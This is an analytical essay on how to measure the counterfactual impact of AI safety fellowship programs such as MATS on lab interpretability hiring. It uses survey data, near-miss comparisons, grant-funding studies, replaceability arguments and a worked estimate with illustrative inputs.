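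Without a response rate, readers can't tell how far a survey result might be from the true figure for all alumni. MATS is one of the two programs that published one. In its 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 46% of alumni responded, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

Thomas-Walters could check only what the programs had made public, so her audit shows that outsiders can't tell whether the programs work, not that they fail. In response to her post, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, published its own impact assessment. That assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but still no comparison group.

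### The selection effect

A program can have an excellent placement rate without helping anyone if it admits people who would have done well anyway. This is called a selection effect. Suppose a program admits the 50 most capable and determined of 500 applicants and gives them no training or other support. Many of the 50 will still be working in AI safety two years later, and the program can truthfully advertise the percentage.

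Thomas-Walters suspects that MATS may be reporting something similar, because 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway.

The 30% were clearly keen, but when MATS asked some alumni why they would have accepted so little money, they also mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. Being keen doesn't mean a lab would have hired them, either. One respondent in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* had spent years applying for every AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and was starting to doubt that they could make a difference.

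Ability is probably the more important part of the selection effect for lab jobs. In Winter 2023–24, 40% of the scholars MATS accepted had a perfect score on its coding test, compared with 15% of all applicants. A lab would also prefer people who can program well, so the accepted scholars would have had an advantage over MATS's other applicants even if they had never attended the program.

AI Safety Camp puts beginners into project teams for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an independent review that the camp paid for, concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Arb's researchers put more trust in their data on later, virtual camps because they worried that the early, in-person camps had attracted people who were already interested. The 5–10% can't be applied to MATS, which is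 longer, more selective and much better funded. But a program's counterfactual figure is likely to be a good deal lower than its placement rate.

The audit covers all of AI safety, and only some of its criticisms apply fully to interpretability. The lack of a comparison group matters just as much, since Nanda's stream is part of MATS. The argument from motivation is weaker for lab jobs. A determined person can usually do some kind of safety work, if only by researching independently, as 29% of the alumni in the MATS survey were, but determination alone isn't enough to get hired by Google DeepMind. A program could therefore add few people to the field but still make a large difference to who reaches a lab team.

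### What participants think would have happened

At the start of the Winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have been doing if MATS didn't exist. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with one. Another 21% said working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said taking classes.

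So at most 37% expected to be doing alignment research that winter without MATS. These answers are more believable than most because the scholars gave them before MATS had done much for them. However, the question covered only that winter, and someone who would have spent it writing ordinary software might have applied to Anthropic in the spring.

Without MATS, one scholar would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, a similar program in Berkeley, or back to a PhD if Astra didn't exist either. This matters to a funder who supports only one program, because some of MATS's strongest applicants would go elsewhere if it closed. They now have many options. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent shortages Thomas-Walters cites, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The programs together could be essential to the field even if it could manage without any one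 of them.

In MATS's alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The published figure combines these two very different answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" a 75% chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 23% of the publications if everyone in the 78% had said "possibly", and about 59% if everyone had said "probably". MATS presumably has the separate figures and could publish them.

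The question was also about publications rather than careers, and the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Someone might never have written a particular post without MATS and still have joined a lab at the same time. The same limitation applies to the survey's figures on speed, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months.

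The survey's questions about jobs don't settle whether alumni would have reached lab teams without MATS. Just over half the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Only 8% of these alumni said MATS had not contributed to their progress. The rest credited it with benefits such as better research or technical skills (49%) and credentials that employers could recognise (38%). But alumni who would have passed the interviews anyway could still say that MATS had helped.

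A few alumni make stronger claims. One told MATS after the 2024 extension that a safety organisation had hired them, "which probably only happened because of MATS". That person may well be right, but alumni can't know how their careers would have gone without the program. Some will give too much credit to a program they enjoyed, or to their own talent.

### How a near-miss comparison works

Rejected applicants give a better idea of what would have happened without the program. They are weaker on average than the people admitted, but those who just missed a place should be very similar to those who just got one. If the careers of these two groups then differ, the program is a likely reason.

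Imagine that several programs score applicants out of 100 and admit everyone with 70 or more. Eighteen months after the admission decisions, a researcher looks up who is working full-time in AI safety. The invented results for the 160 applicants nearest the cutoff are:

| Score | Admitted | Applicants | In AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 65–69 | No | 40 | 14 (35%) |
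| 70–74 | Yes | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| 75–79 | Yes | 40 | 24 (60%) |

The rate was 57.5% for everyone admitted and 32.5% for everyone rejected, a difference of 25 percentage points. Some of this difference is due to selection, because applicants with higher scores do better even within each group. Between the two score bands next to the cutoff, the difference is 20 points.

That is still slightly too high. On both sides of the cutoff, an applicant's chances rise by 5 points from one band to the next. If the program had no effect, the rise from 30% to 35% would continue, and about 40% of applicants in the 70–74 band would be working in AI safety. The actual figure is 55%, so the estimated effect of the program is 15 points. Of the 22 people in that band who work in the field, 16 would have been there anyway and 6 are there because of the program. This is the idea behind a regression discontinuity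 design, which fits a trend on each side of a cutoff and measures the jump between them.

The method assumes that only admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. A researcher can check this by comparing what applicants on either side had done before they applied. If those just above the cutoff already had twice as many papers as those just below it, the two groups weren't alike to begin with.

Thomas-Walters argues that AI safety programs could do this cheaply with records they already hold. The programs score applicants numerically and reject most of them, and anyone can look up many of the applicants' later jobs and papers online. She would use full-time AI safety work as the main outcome and publications as a secondary one. She adds that applicants gave their details for an admission decision, not a study, so a program should get their consent or document a legitimate reason for using the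 data.

### Near misses for research grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this method to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranked the applicants and gave grants strictly in that order, down to a threshold. Bol and his colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, whose scores were almost as high.

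Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the original grant. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years later (28% against 19%). But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold. The grant seems to have advanced people's careers without making their research measurably more productive or influential.

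Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the near misses applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Departures from academia or the country didn't explain this difference. Among applicants, about 25% of the near misses and 44% of the winners succeeded. The winners may have had time to write better proposals, or the earlier grant may have impressed reviewers.

The same could happen with MATS. A rejected applicant might decide they aren't good enough for Anthropic and never apply. A near-miss comparison would then make the program look more useful than it is, because it compares admitted applicants with rejected ones, and the program's rejections wouldn't have discouraged anyone if it had never existed. Applying may also encourage some people, since Nanda says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed his research exercise so much that they kept going.

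The Dutch result may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for 14 grant programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point difference therefore came from differences between the applicants, and a funder who compared only the overall rates would have overestimated the grant's benefit several times over. Traag and colleagues also found that early winners did better mainly because they applied more often, not because reviewers gave them higher scores.

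Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern among 814 medical researchers who had reached the final stage of a UK funding competition. They weighted the data so that winners and losers matched on age, earlier publications, previous funding and other characteristics. The winners went on to receive more research money, but overall they didn't publish more or receive more citations. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men.

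Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won a similar award from another funder. That makes sense for measuring the effect of having an award, but a study of MATS should include rejected applicants who went through another program. If one of them then joined Anthropic, that would be some of the best evidence available that MATS wasn't necessary.

*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* offers a closer comparison to MATS because the program it studies provided training as well as money. Of 65 trainees, 72% later won funding from the US National Institutes of Health, compared with 58% of 180 rejected applicants. Both groups published just under three papers a year. The rejected applicants included people who weren't close to being accepted, so selection probably explains some of the 14-point gap. The funding figures also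 cover only people who stayed in this kind of research, so they leave out any effect the program had by persuading people to stay.

In all these studies, the evidence that an early success helped people win the next competition is clearer than the evidence that it improved their output. Hiring at a lab is also a competition, so MATS could be the reason someone gets hired, perhaps because of a reference or a recognised name, without having made them a much better researcher. However, most of these awards mainly gave people money and time. Nanda meets his scholars every week and criticises their experiments, so there is more reason to expect their research to improve.

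### Small cohorts and mentors who choose

Each band in the invented example had only 40 people, so the 20-point difference between the bands on either side of the cutoff could easily be luck. The true difference might be anything from about zero to 40 points. Most AI safety programs admit fewer than 40 people in a whole cohort.

The problem is much worse for lab interpretability jobs because so few people get them. Seven of Nanda's first 50 scholars (14%) were doing interpretability at frontier labs when he counted. If the figure would have been 7% without the program, then by a standard calculation a study would need about 300 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nanda takes about 16 scholars a year, so even if all of them had been narrowly admitted, he would need almost 19 years to reach 300.

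A study that measured a broader outcome, such as full-time AI safety work, would be feasible. If the program raised the share of people doing that work from 50% to 75%, about 55 people in each group would be enough to detect the increase.

Other small programs have combined many years of data to get a larger sample. A mentored fellowship at the US National Cancer Institute takes only 10 to 15 people a year. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* compared its alumni with people who had been interviewed but not selected, and *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* later covered 355 alumni and 569 applicants from 1987 to 2024. AI safety programs can't wait that long, so Thomas-Walters suggests combining data from several programs instead. But the result would be an average across those programs, which might not hold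 for Nanda's stream.

Another difficulty is that MATS mentors choose their own fellows, so no single score decides who gets in. In Winter 2023–24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, and some people with perfect coding scores were rejected. A mentor may also turn down a strong applicant whose interests don't fit the project. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of postdoctoral fellowships, warns that discontinuity designs have significant limitations and that researchers should check whether the approach is valid before using it.

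MATS may still be able to make a less exact comparison by asking each mentor for the last applicant they accepted and the first they turned down. Most of the grant programs that Traag and colleagues studied had no strict cutoff either. They estimated where the cutoff effectively was and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Comparisons without a strict cutoff require stronger assumptions, because whatever tipped a close decision could also affect the person's later career.

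Nanda's stream has its own comparison group, because he takes only about eight people from the online phase into the full program. He could follow the people he ranked ninth to sixteenth. His ranking should be more reliable than one based on application forms, because he has watched everyone do research. But the people in this comparison group have already had five weeks of training, and some go on to work with other MATS mentors or finish their papers with Nanda's help. If they did nearly as well as the eight, the full program might add little, or the first five weeks might add a lot.

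One reader of the audit made a more ambitious proposal, that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that AGI may be only a few years away and that every cohort counts. He said mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best people, and MATS can't make them accept others. He also noted that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a randomised trial, but Thomas-Walters replied that looking back at old applications would avoid them. Nobody would have to change a cohort or take a fellow they hadn't chosen.

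A backward-looking study is easier to manipulate, because a program could analyse its own data in private and publish the result only if it looked good. To prevent this, the program could publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone looks at the outcomes, and have the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in.

### The best few researchers

A near-miss comparison measures a program's effect on the last people it admits. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety courses said these people aren't the main reason for running a course. In a class of 15, the commenter expected the top three to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and couldn't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of an intake later performing in the top tenth. If that is typical, a study could find no effect at the cutoff and miss most of the program's value.

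Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. They may do the most important work, but the program can't take much credit for it. She accepts that a near-miss study is more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

Which of them is right depends on how likely the best people were to reach a lab without the program. Suppose a cohort of ten includes one person whose work at a lab would be worth 100 units and nine whose work would be worth 5 units each. This example ignores, for now, whom the lab would otherwise have hired. If each of the nine had a 40% chance of reaching a lab anyway, the program adds 27 units through them (9 × 5 × 0.6). If the strongest researcher had a 95% chance, the program adds only 5 units through that person. If that chance was 60%, it adds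 40 units, more than through the other nine combined. The two contributions are equal when the strongest researcher's chance is 73%.

Nobody has measured how likely interpretability researchers were to reach lab teams without an outside program. Conmy and Engels both had several strong papers before they joined Nanda's stream, so 95% might be about right for them. That figure would be too high for the scholars who arrived with hardly any experience of mechanistic interpretability. If one of those scholars later became a star researcher, the program might deserve a great deal of credit. It may also deserve some credit for helping someone who was certain to succeed start earlier.

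The argument also assumes that selectors can recognise the best people in advance, and they may not be able to. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgment of one group, and it conflicts with what the course organiser remembers. But if the strongest researchers often look ordinary when they apply, some will be near the cutoff, and a large enough near-miss study would include them.

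### Assessments that funders haven't published

Better evidence may already exist. Replying to the audit, Kidd said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact internally several times, in great detail, but had never published the results. He supposed it had done the same for its other large grantees. He agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but said it would need people who understand AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. He thought Coefficient Giving employed most of the best evaluators, so its private work might be better than a weak independent study.

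It's hard to give these investigations much weight without seeing them. They presumably satisfied the people who paid for them. But a grantmaker usually asks whether a program is a better use of money than the alternatives, and could reasonably decide that it is without knowing how many alumni would have reached a lab anyway. Several readers urged Coefficient Giving to publish its analyses so that other donors and the programs could learn from them.

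MATS has begun to address the problem itself. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to track what happens to its fellows and work out what each additional fellow or mentor is worth. The advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be" and sets "counterfactual, marginal impact" as the standard, rather than a raw count of good outcomes.

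The advertisement mentions data on fellows and on how MATS selected them, but doesn't mention following up rejected applicants. The analyst is due to start by December 2026. By then, at least 18 months will have passed since MATS rejected applicants to cohorts that started by mid-2025.

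## Would the labs have hired someone equally good?

Even if a researcher would not have joined Anthropic without a mentorship program, the program adds little to the interpretability team if the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good. In the earlier formula, *d* × (*a* − *r*), the program's contribution shrinks as *r*, the value of the replacement's work, approaches *a*, the value of the alumnus's work.

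Hardly anyone has studied this. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close to addressing it, 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. That doesn't show how good the employer's next-best candidate was.

### What stops a team from growing

A lab team may stop growing because it runs out of people worth hiring, because the company won't approve more posts, or because nobody has time to manage newcomers. The value of a placement depends on which of these is the limit.

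If good applicants are scarce, a post stays empty until one turns up. During that time *r* is zero, so all the work of an alumnus who fills the post is work the lab would otherwise have gone without. Kidd's description of the job market fits this case.

If a lab has approved three positions and ten good people apply, each person it hires takes a position that another good applicant could have filled. A program then improves the team only if it supplies someone better than the person the lab would otherwise have hired.

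If managers' time is scarce, a new researcher's value depends partly on how much supervision they need. Suppose, hypothetically, that a manager has ten hours a week for supervision and each junior researcher takes two. The manager can support five juniors, and a sixth can contribute only by displacing one of them. A researcher who needs only one hour a week frees half the time another junior would need, and a new manager makes room for five more juniors.

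In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. For technical organisations, the main limit on hiring was managers' time. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore turn away promising people and look for those who can work almost alone from the start. As a result, they can have many talented applicants and still not fill a post.

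Some larger organisations, by contrast, could have absorbed more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. Teichman doesn't name these organisations, so it is unclear whether they include Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

In early 2026 Anthropic was hiring interpretability engineers and scientists but had no open posts for research managers in the field, though it invited people to express interest. Anthropic's *Join our team*, a list of vacancies from that spring, shows the same pattern. The company had evidently approved posts for researchers and wasn't urgently looking outside for people to manage them. It may have had enough managers or preferred to promote researchers who already knew the work.

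The Google DeepMind safety team under Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, was recruiting for several roles in July 2026. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote that they had no single type of candidate in mind and just wanted "excellent people". Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists interpretability as one of five areas in which the company was prioritising hires.

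Neither lab seems to have been short of approved posts in 2026. But job adverts don't show how many good people the labs turned down, or whether they turned them down because nobody had time to supervise them.

### Junior researchers and research leads

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The two lab teams together had about 33 members in mid-2025. If both teams doubled in a year, they would hire one person for every 60 to 75 graduates. Most graduates work on other subjects, but if one in ten did interpretability, there would still be six to eight of them for each post, not counting people who never attended a fellowship.

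MATS had more suitable applicants than places, too. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for Summer 2026 and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. A mentor who lost a fellow would often have had a substitute. These figures cover every subject at MATS, though, and a lab job is harder to get than a fellowship.

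A large number of applicants doesn't guarantee enough good ones. Żurek notes that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Their staff, like some employers, would apparently rather leave a place empty than give it to a weak candidate.

The roles Żurek considers scarce are mostly more senior or further from research. They include experienced researchers who can mentor others, research managers, computer security specialists, people who combine technical and policy skills, operations staff and grantmakers. Of these, an interpretability team mainly needs the mentors and managers. She also points out that someone can manage researchers very well without being a great researcher, so some fellows who plan to do research might achieve more as managers.

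The people MATS Research interviewed similarly said that talented juniors were arriving faster than organisations could develop them, while people who could set a research agenda and supervise others were hard to find. Iterators, who run the experiments, were still the type most in demand, provided they needed very little help.

These two findings are not independent, because Żurek relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, including Teichman's interviews. She warned readers that this could bias her review, and she had been in AI safety for only four months. Teichman's report summarises impressions from the whole field, so it can't show how many people a particular interpretability team turned away. MATS has an interest in the report's conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring, but it gains nothing by saying that organisations struggle to absorb juniors, which makes that part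 more believable.

On this evidence, the labs could probably replace a typical junior alumnus fairly easily, but not a research lead. Programs mostly produce juniors, but some become leads quickly. Conmy went from a grant to running a team at Google DeepMind in about two years.

A program eases the shortage of research leads only if its alumni become leads more often, or sooner, than the people they displaced. If Google DeepMind had hired someone else in Conmy's place, that person would also have gained experience at the lab and might be leading a team by now, so Conmy's career alone doesn't show that the program added a lead.

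### Replacing one alumnus or all of them

When a lab fills several posts, the best candidate it rejected would have replaced any hire who had never applied. Suppose a lab has three posts and six candidates, whose work would be worth 30, 14, 11, 10, 9 and 4 units a year, and it hires the best three. If the candidate worth 11 had never applied, the lab would have hired the one worth 10 and lost only 1 unit a year, but it would have lost 20 if the candidate worth 30 had never applied, because the replacement would have been the same person.

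So *r* is much the same for everyone the lab hires, and the value of a placement depends mostly on how good the alumnus is. This supports Kidd's policy of selecting the strongest applicants. But as Thomas-Walters argued, those applicants are also the most likely to reach a lab without help.

Now suppose the candidates worth 14, 11 and 10 all trained at the same program and would not have applied without it. If only the first were missing, the lab would lose 4 units. If only the second were missing, it would lose 1, and if only the third were missing, it would lose nothing, because it didn't hire that candidate. These losses add up to 5 units. But if the program had never existed, all three would be missing, and the lab would have hired the candidates worth 9 and 4 instead. Its total would have been 43 rather than 55, a loss of 12.

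A lab could therefore have found someone nearly as good as each alumnus it hired, even though the program as a whole made a large difference, because the replacement was often another alumnus. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more fellow should use the smaller figure, which is the difference a single alumnus makes. Closing MATS would hurt the labs' hiring more than the sum of those individual differences suggests, and closing every program at once would hurt it even more.

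### Where else the labs find people

Neither lab has to recruit from outside programs. According to Anthropic's early 2026 job listing, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a good candidate has a strong record of scientific research "in any field" and has done some interpretability work. The company asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and pays $315,000 to $560,000 a year.

In a 2023 recruiting post, Anthropic said most of its interpretability team had come from careers in other fields, and that replicating a published result would count as enough engagement with the subject to apply. Many physicists or biologists could meet that standard after a few months of work in their spare time. One team member who replied to the post had switched from astronomy about a year earlier, and another had paused a PhD to join.

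A scientist from another field might need time to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program alumnus does work worth 10 units a year from the start, while a former physicist does 4 units in the first year and 10 a year after that. By hiring the alumnus instead of the physicist, the lab gains 6 units in total, however long the alumnus stays. That gain could disappear if the physicist's longer research experience eventually made them the better researcher.

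For engineering jobs, Anthropic's alternative to hiring an alumnus would probably be an experienced programmer from another technology company. In 2024 Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability. The work includes collecting and shuffling petabytes of model activations, which takes experience that a twelve-week research project rarely provides. For the job of *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic looks for five to ten or more years of building software and some experience of AI research projects. The median MATS fellow is 27, so most would struggle to show that much software experience, though Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't match every point.

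The people MATS Research interviewed said that frontier companies also move their own engineers, who already know the companies' systems, into many of the jobs building safety techniques into products. A fellow from outside has a better chance of getting a research job.

Some jobs need a less common mix of skills. When Google DeepMind set up its applied interpretability team, it wanted someone who had worked in machine learning engineering and had done some hands-on research into the internals of language models. Fewer ordinary software engineers or physicists would have both kinds of experience, so an alumnus of Nanda's stream who had worked as an engineer might be harder to replace there than on a team that wanted only one.

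Doctoral programs are another source of researchers. A job posting elsewhere in Google, *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects*, lists a PhD among its minimum qualifications, which would rule out many people whose main research training was a fellowship. But the two groups overlap, since some of Nanda's scholars are machine learning PhD students. If one of them hadn't attended MATS, the lab might have hired another student from the same department.

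Anthropic also trains its own recruits. It gives its fellows four months of funding and mentorship, regardless of their previous experience. They work mainly with open models and public tools, much as people at an outside program do. According to an unofficial copy of a 2026 Anthropic announcement, more than 40% of the first cohort later joined the company full-time, and the subjects for the 2026 cohorts included mechanistic interpretability.

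That is a much higher rate than the seven in 50 of Nanda's scholars who were doing interpretability at frontier labs, but Anthropic's figure includes every kind of job at the company. Still, it shows that Anthropic can find and train people without an outside program. If MATS closed, the company could perhaps admit more fellows, including some who would otherwise have gone to MATS, and hire from among them.

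Anthropic's fellows need mentors too, so if managers' time is the limit, Anthropic can't expand its fellowship much without taking its researchers away from other work. An outside program whose mentors work at a university or a nonprofit saves the lab from having to supervise the trainees. Nanda's stream saves Google DeepMind less supervision, because the lab's own employee does the mentoring.

### Screening

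A program can also help a lab choose among people who would have applied anyway. The hiring managers Teichman interviewed considered having worked with a candidate, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, better evidence than qualifications, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to a professor's letter, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Suppose a strong researcher is worth 10 units a year to a lab and a weak one is worth 2. If the lab's usual process picks a strong researcher 60% of the time and a weak one otherwise, its average hire is worth 6.8 units a year. If a reliable reference from a mentor raises the success rate to 80%, the average rises to 8.4, a gain of 1.6 units a year for each hire. The lab gains this even if the program taught the person nothing and brought nobody new into the field. It may also save time that a manager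 would have spent on a weak researcher, and that time could be worth more than the 1.6 units.

The program also saves search time. For Summer 2026, MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then to score applications against set criteria. On the largest track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Mentors then reviewed the remaining 804 applicants and interviewed or tested many of them. A lab that starts with the 126 who received offers skips a lot of work, if MATS chose well. It's too early to know whether it did, because this was the first cohort MATS selected through a central review.

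MATS probably saves labs less in hiring than it appears to. A lab still runs its own interviews, and it would have received applications from other people without MATS. Hiring managers also told MATS Research that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. MATS's extensions should help with this.

If screening is the main benefit, the present kind of program may be an expensive way to provide it. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials designed purely for hiring. Organisations could assess four or five times as many candidates, but would get much less research. An even cheaper suggestion was for mentors to give every departing fellow a standard evaluation, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

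Screening can also move good researchers between organizations without adding any to the field. When a reference helps Anthropic hire a strong candidate who would otherwise have gone to METR, the field benefits only if that person does better work at Anthropic than they would have at METR. Applicants without a well-known mentor may also lose jobs to alumni who are no better, and the program's placement rate will rise each time this happens.

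### AI systems and junior staff

AI systems can now write code and run experiments that a lab might once have given to a junior researcher. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research in late 2025 that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years and that AI agents were beginning to build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed and ask for something better. Juniors often accepted the bad code and left colleagues to rewrite it.

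The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable. MATS Research added in a reply to a reader that the labs still wanted iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace their skills within a few years.

If that happens, a lab that loses a candidate for a junior research role might give part of the work to AI agents instead of hiring another person. As the agents improved, *r* would rise even if nothing about the candidate changed. A program that mainly taught people to run experiments quickly would then add very little.

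AI could also make good judgment harder to replace. Suppose one researcher picks a useful experiment half the time and another a quarter of the time. If each runs ten experiments a year by hand, the first gets 5 useful results and the second gets 2.5. If AI agents run a hundred experiments for each of them, they get 50 and 25, so the gap grows from 2.5 to 25. This assumes people can check a hundred results as carefully as ten, which they probably can't. But if the assumption is even roughly right, a program that improves scholars' judgment, or finds people who already have good judgment, becomes more valuable as automation improves.

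AI systems could make juniors easier or harder to supervise. A junior who can get help from one may ask their supervisor fewer questions about code, but may also produce far more work for the supervisor to read.

The evidence for this is thin. The interviews recorded expectations and are almost a year old, a long time in AI. MATS hasn't formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report held up. Labs also preferred experienced staff before these tools were so capable, and MATS scholars were already complaining about it in 2024. Both labs were still recruiting for interpretability in 2026, so automation hadn't ended the demand for people, but their adverts don't show how many new hires were junior.

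### What hiring records would show

The labs' hiring records could go a long way towards settling the question. The most useful would be how long each post stayed open, how good the runner-up was, and how often a search ended without a hire. Each possible limit on a team's growth should leave a different pattern:

| What is scarce | Time to fill a post | Runner-up | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
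| Good applicants | Long | Usually nobody the lab would hire | Common |
| Approved posts | Short | Often someone the lab would gladly hire | Rare |
| Managers' time | Short for juniors, long for senior staff | Capable, but needs too much supervision | Mostly for senior posts |

Public adverts are poor evidence of how long a post stayed empty. Anthropic was advertising for interpretability researchers in 2023 and was still doing so in spring 2026, but it hired many people in between, so no single post necessarily stayed empty for three years. To measure how long posts take to fill, a lab would need to record when it approved each one and when someone accepted it.

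A job's location requirements also affect how many people could replace an alumnus. An older version of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job posting offered a choice of San Francisco, London, New York, Seattle or remote work. In the early 2026 version, the job is based in San Francisco, with remote work only for exceptional candidates. A good researcher who can't leave London might have been a realistic replacement under the old terms but not under the new ones.

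Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers at the time of each hire who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The timing matters because a manager who has worked with the new hire for a year may find it hard to judge the alternative fairly. Managers should also say whether the runner-up came from the same program. If most runners-up did, the lab could easily replace any one alumnus but might still depend heavily on the program.

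A researcher could then see what the runners-up were doing two years later. The comparison would be imperfect, since people at a lab have more computing power and may not be free to publish everything they find. MATS could similarly track the 63 people on its Summer 2026 waiting list. If several of them soon had interpretability jobs at the labs, that would suggest good replacements were easy to find.

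Failed searches need to be explained as well as counted. A search may fail because nobody was good enough, because the chosen candidate took another offer, or because the company withdrew the post. Only the first reason clearly points to a shortage of qualified people. If both teams doubled from their mid-2025 size, they would make only about 33 hires between them, so their managers could answer these questions for every hire in an afternoon or two.

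## A worked estimate of the split between people and papers

Without the labs' hiring records, any estimate of the split is mostly guesswork, but writing the guesses down lets a funder see which ones change the answer. The example below uses two numbers from Nanda's record as of August 2025: seven alumni doing interpretability at frontier labs, and 30 papers. Every other input is illustrative.

### Researcher-years

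This estimate uses researcher-years to compare hires with papers. A researcher-year is the value of one year's work by a typical member of a lab interpretability team, so a paper worth half a researcher-year is as useful as six months of that person's work.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, used a similar unit in 2023 to compare its own programs with others. The unit was a year of a research scientist's work, adjusted for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their subject. A program's benefit was the expected number of these years with the program, minus the number without it.

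The center's estimates ranged from 4.7 years of research per million dollars, for a $9 million program called Atlas, to 29,000, for a social event at a machine learning conference. The event cost $5,200 and supposedly produced 150 years of research. That is hard to believe, and the center warned against taking such numbers too literally.

### The basic calculation

Let *s* be the share of a hire's value that the replacement would not have supplied, or (*a* − *r*)/*a* in the terms of the earlier formula. It runs from 0 for an equally good replacement to 1 for a post that would have stayed empty. The value of the people is then

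$$\text{people} = H \times [\,p \times L + (1 - p) \times t\,] \times s$$

and the value of the papers is

$$\text{papers} = N \times v \times q$$

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *H*, alumni at frontier labs | 7 | Nanda's count |
| *p*, chance that a hire would never have arrived without the program | 0.2 | Illustration |
| *L*, years that such a person spends at the lab | 4 | Illustration |
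| *t*, years of acceleration for everyone else | 0.5 | Illustration |
| *s*, share that the replacement would not have supplied | 0.3 | Illustration |
| *N*, papers | 30 | Nanda's count |
| *v*, researcher-years per paper | 0.5 | Illustration |
| *q*, share of papers that would not otherwise exist | 0.4 | Illustration |

On average, the program adds 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2 years at a lab for each hire, or 8.4 years for seven hires. But without the program, the labs would have hired other people who would have supplied 70% of that value, so the net gain is about 2.5 researcher-years. The papers are worth 30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 researcher-years.

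With these inputs, the papers are worth more than twice as much as the people. The two are equal when *s* is 0.71, so the people are worth more only if each replacement would have done less than 29% as much good as the alumnus. That seems unlikely for a typical junior researcher but plausible for someone who soon leads a team.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and holds the others fixed. The last column gives the value of *s* at which people and papers would be equal.

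| Change | People | Papers | Equal at *s* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.0 | 0.71 |
| Chance of never arriving: 5% | 1.4 | 6.0 | Never |
| Chance of never arriving: 50% | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0.38 |
| Time at the lab: 8 years | 4.2 | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| Acceleration: 2 years | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.36 |
| Work inside a lab worth three times as much | 7.6 | 6.0 | 0.24 |
| Value of a paper: 0.1 researcher-years | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
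| Papers that would not otherwise exist: 20% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| One paper worth ten others | 2.5 | 7.8 | 0.93 |

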